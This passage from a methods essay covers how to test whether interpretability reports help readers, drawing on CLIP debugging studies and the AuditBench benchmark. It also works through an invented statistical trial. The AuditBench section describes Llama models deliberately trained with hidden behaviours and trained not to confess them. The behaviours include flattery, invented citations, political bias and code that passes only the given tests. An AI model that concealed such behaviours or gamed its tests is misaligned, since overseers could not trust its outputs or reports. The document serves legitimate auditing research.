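The study has limits. Its participants were recruited online and had no money or responsibility at stake. Bias against women is so well known that seeing "sex" among the inputs may have alerted them to it. The fairer model was also a different type and slightly less accurate, so the two models differed in more than fairness. These limits don't weaken the result in the last row, where both groups saw the same model.

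### Eight experts who could change the model

People might rely less on appearances if they could test an explanation themselves. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers while they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, misleading words in a picture caused the error. In the other, swapping a man for a woman moved the model's guess towards a lower-status job. The experts first saw a ranked list of SAE features with example images. After they had formed an idea of the cause, or stopped making progress, they also received a slider for each feature:

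new activation = old activation × (1 + m), with m between −1 and 1.

Setting the slider to −1 turns the feature off, and setting it to 1 doubles its strength. All eight experts corrected both errors, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the misleading text and 1.5 for the job. Seven mainly switched off suspicious features. Before they had the slider, two experts strongly trusted the explanations because they seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes.

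That is a better reason for trust, but the number of corrected errors is weak evidence of understanding. One participant corrected the error involving misleading text on the fourth attempt without recognizing the problem or finding the responsible feature. The correct label was visible next to each image, and two participants just strengthened features for that label. Strengthening "banana" makes the model more likely to predict "banana", whatever caused the error. Only one of the eight participants understood what the slider did, and four thought it changed the model's weights.

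Labarta and colleagues can't separate the effect of the slider from the effect of practice, because everyone received it second and did the tasks in the same order. Every error was corrected, so a better tool could not have improved the result. One participant asked for a problem they could not have solved by looking at the picture.

Three of the experts pointed out that correcting a single prediction doesn't guarantee that the change works elsewhere, and one wanted a global score to show whether a local repair was worth its side effects. A trial of a report should therefore test each reader's chosen repair on new inputs and count the errors, rather than checking only the original example.

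### AI agents as readers

The readers in *AuditBench* (February 2026) were AI agents. The study used 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Two of the four versions with each behaviour learned it from example conversations, and the other two from documents describing it. All 56 were also trained not to confess, with a stricter method used for one version in each pair.

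An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted its ten guesses. It could always hold ordinary conversations, and in most runs it had one more tool. The developers repeated every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tool added to conversation | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, having it write the user's message, or having it continue raw text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
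| The same three techniques, with a second model that writes and runs up to 100 prompts at once | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Activation oracle, or steering towards a confession | The best white-box tools, but below all three automated techniques |
| SAE features, or the logit lens (which translates a middle layer into predicted words) | Little benefit |

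With two of these additions, the agent did worse than with no extra tool. Steering for honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its effort on false leads. With the Petri summaries, the agent found deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but found excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. It questioned the model roughly a third as often after reading the summaries, so it missed things it would otherwise have found.

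The developers call the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent achieves with it the tool-to-agent gap. They give three explanations for it. Noisy results distract the agent. The agent also neglects some tools, and it never tried raw-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Finally, recognizing evidence for a known fault is much easier than working out the fault from the evidence. For example, one model secretly wrote programs that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

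SAE features did help in other cases. One group of models criticized proposed regulation of AI, and the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had the SAE. The SAE showed features about AI governance, which made policy an obvious topic to ask about next.

This suggests that a researcher writing a report should state the suspected fault and the next test to run, rather than list features and leave readers to infer both. She should leave out signals that are mostly noise, or say how often they are wrong. She also shouldn't judge the report's clarity herself, because she already knows the answer and will recognize it in hints that mean nothing to other readers. The success of the automated techniques also suggests doing as much of the work as possible for the reader. That evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because these tools supplied far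 more model outputs as well as organizing them better.

These results don't show how people would read the same material. The sixteen runs all used one agent, so they are more like repeated answers from one reader than answers from sixteen readers. An engineer might know the product, ask a colleague or remember a similar bug, but she might also lose interest and skip part of the page. The agent was a small model from 2025, and the developers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. A run also counted as a success if one of its ten guesses was right, but an engineer wouldn't want nine wrong diagnoses along with the correct one. Since every model had a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often a tool would lead someone to see a fault in a model that has none.

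A researcher can still pilot a draft report on an agent in minutes and fix whatever confuses the agent before she asks busy people to take part. If agents will act on the report in practice, she should include them in the main test too.

### A procedure for testing a report

The steps below combine lessons from these studies. Nobody has tested them as a complete procedure.

1. Choose a decision that the readers make in their work, and write down the right answer for each case in advance.
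2. Plant known faults in some models and leave others sound, so that the right action is sometimes to do nothing.
3. Randomly assign readers to the report or to a simpler baseline, such as a table of ordinary test results.
4. Tell everyone what share of the models are faulty and how many points each outcome earns or costs.
5. Record each reader's decision, her confidence that it is right, and the time she took.
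6. Apply the repairs that readers chose to new inputs, and score the results.

How researchers plant a fault can change the outcome. In *AuditBench*, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over the tools, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Raw-text completion did best on models that had learned from documents, probably because continuing a text resembles their training. Planting each fault in at least two ways is safer. Even then, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training.

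The trial needs to include some models that don't need repair, because otherwise a report that always recommends a repair would get a perfect score. The comparison group needs to receive the results of ordinary tests, since engineers already have those. If the group receives nothing, the trial can show only that some information is better than none.

Readers' confidence is most useful as a percentage, because the researcher can then compare it with how often they are right. If readers who say they are 90% sure are right only 60% of the time, the report is too persuasive. The time readers take also matters, because people take longer in studies than they would at work. The sessions with CLIP lasted about 40 minutes and the survey of data scientists took about 44, more than most engineers would spend on one finding.

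Readers may also answer from general knowledge without using the report. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME and SHAP. In a pilot, participants relied on what they knew about variables such as the crime rate instead of on the explanation, so the researchers renamed the variables F1 to F5. Renaming prevents this but makes the task artificial. Another solution is to include some cases in which the obvious explanation is wrong.

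### Scoring readers by a rule they know

A reader's best decision depends on the scoring rule, so researchers can't tell whether she decided well if they score her by a rule she never saw. If the support assistant has a 20% chance of a serious fault, a reader who wants to be right as often as possible should ship it, but one who considers a shipped fault ten times as bad as a needless delay should hold it. If researchers apply the second rule without announcing it, they will record a reader who ships the assistant as having trusted it too much, even though she may have understood the report perfectly and been pursuing a different goal.

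The same problem can affect simple comprehension questions. Jalali and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I do not know". If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is more than 0 whenever p is above one third. A cautious participant who doesn't know the rule might choose "I do not know" even when 40% sure, and get a lower score than a bolder participant who is equally well-informed.

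The study of planted data faults nearly had this problem. Participants were asked about the relationship between age and income but received credit for suspecting the data, so one who correctly described the peak at age 38 had answered the question and received no credit. The result is still informative, because a data scientist should be suspicious of such a peak without prompting. But when comparing two reports, it is fairer to tell both groups that some of the data may be faulty.

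### An invented trial

Suppose a team wants to test its report about the support assistant. Each reader sees one version of the assistant and chooses between suppressing direction R, revising the prompt and leaving the assistant alone. Half the versions are faulty. Suppressing R is the right repair for half of those, and revising the prompt is right for the other half. Twenty readers receive the report and 20 receive a table of test results.

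| | Right decisions on faulty versions | Right decisions on sound versions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Table of test results | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The report's readers did better by 25 percentage points. The approximate 95% interval for a difference between two independent groups is

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

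where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of right decisions and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of readers. With 20 readers in each group, the square root is 0.151 and the interval runs from about −5 to 55 points. The report might be a huge improvement or slightly worse than the table. With 100 readers in each group and the same rates, the square root falls to 0.068 and the interval runs from about 12 to 38, so the team could be fairly sure that the report helps.

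If the true gain is 25 points, the small trial, with 20 readers per group, had only about a 38% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 60 readers per group. Detecting a gain from 45% to 55% with the same reliability would take almost 400 per group, which is more engineers than most companies could spare.

Readers with the report found the right repair much more often, but they also repaired sound versions more often, which the total doesn't show. If only 20% of assistants were faulty in practice, the entire gain would disappear, because readers with the report would be right 58% of the time (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%) and readers with the table 60% of the time.

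Whether that matters depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose the loss is 10 for a wrong decision on a faulty assistant and 1 for a needless repair. The average loss is then 0.60 with the report (0.2 × 10% × 10 + 0.8 × 50% × 1) and 1.84 with the table. Without any evidence, the best choice is to revise the prompt every time, for an average loss of 1.80. In this example, the table was no better than having no evidence, while the report reduced the average loss by 1.20, even though its readers were right slightly less often than the table's readers. The team should therefore publish the results for faulty and sound versions separately.

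These calculations assume that readers would make the same choices when 20% of assistants are faulty as when half are, which they shouldn't if they take the odds into account. The team can largely avoid this problem by adjusting the points. Sound assistants outnumber faulty ones four to one in practice, but the trial has equal numbers of each, so the team can divide the penalty for a wrong decision on a faulty version by four, from 10 to 2.5. The best decision after reading the report is then the same in the trial as at work. Real readers may not respond to odds and penalties this exactly, so a team that can recruit enough people should use the true odds in the trial.

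Asking 20 readers about five versions each produces 100 decisions, but these give less information than decisions from 100 separate people, because a careless reader is likely to be careless all five times. If the correlation between any two of a reader's results is 0.2, the 100 decisions give about as much information as 56 from separate people (100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.2)). This is still much better than one decision from each of the 20 readers, provided that readers don't learn the right answers as they go along.

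A team with only a few readers can ask them to think aloud while they decide. Five readers are far too few to estimate how much the report improves decisions, but if a sentence misleads 30% of readers, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five will misread it. The researcher can then rewrite it the same day.
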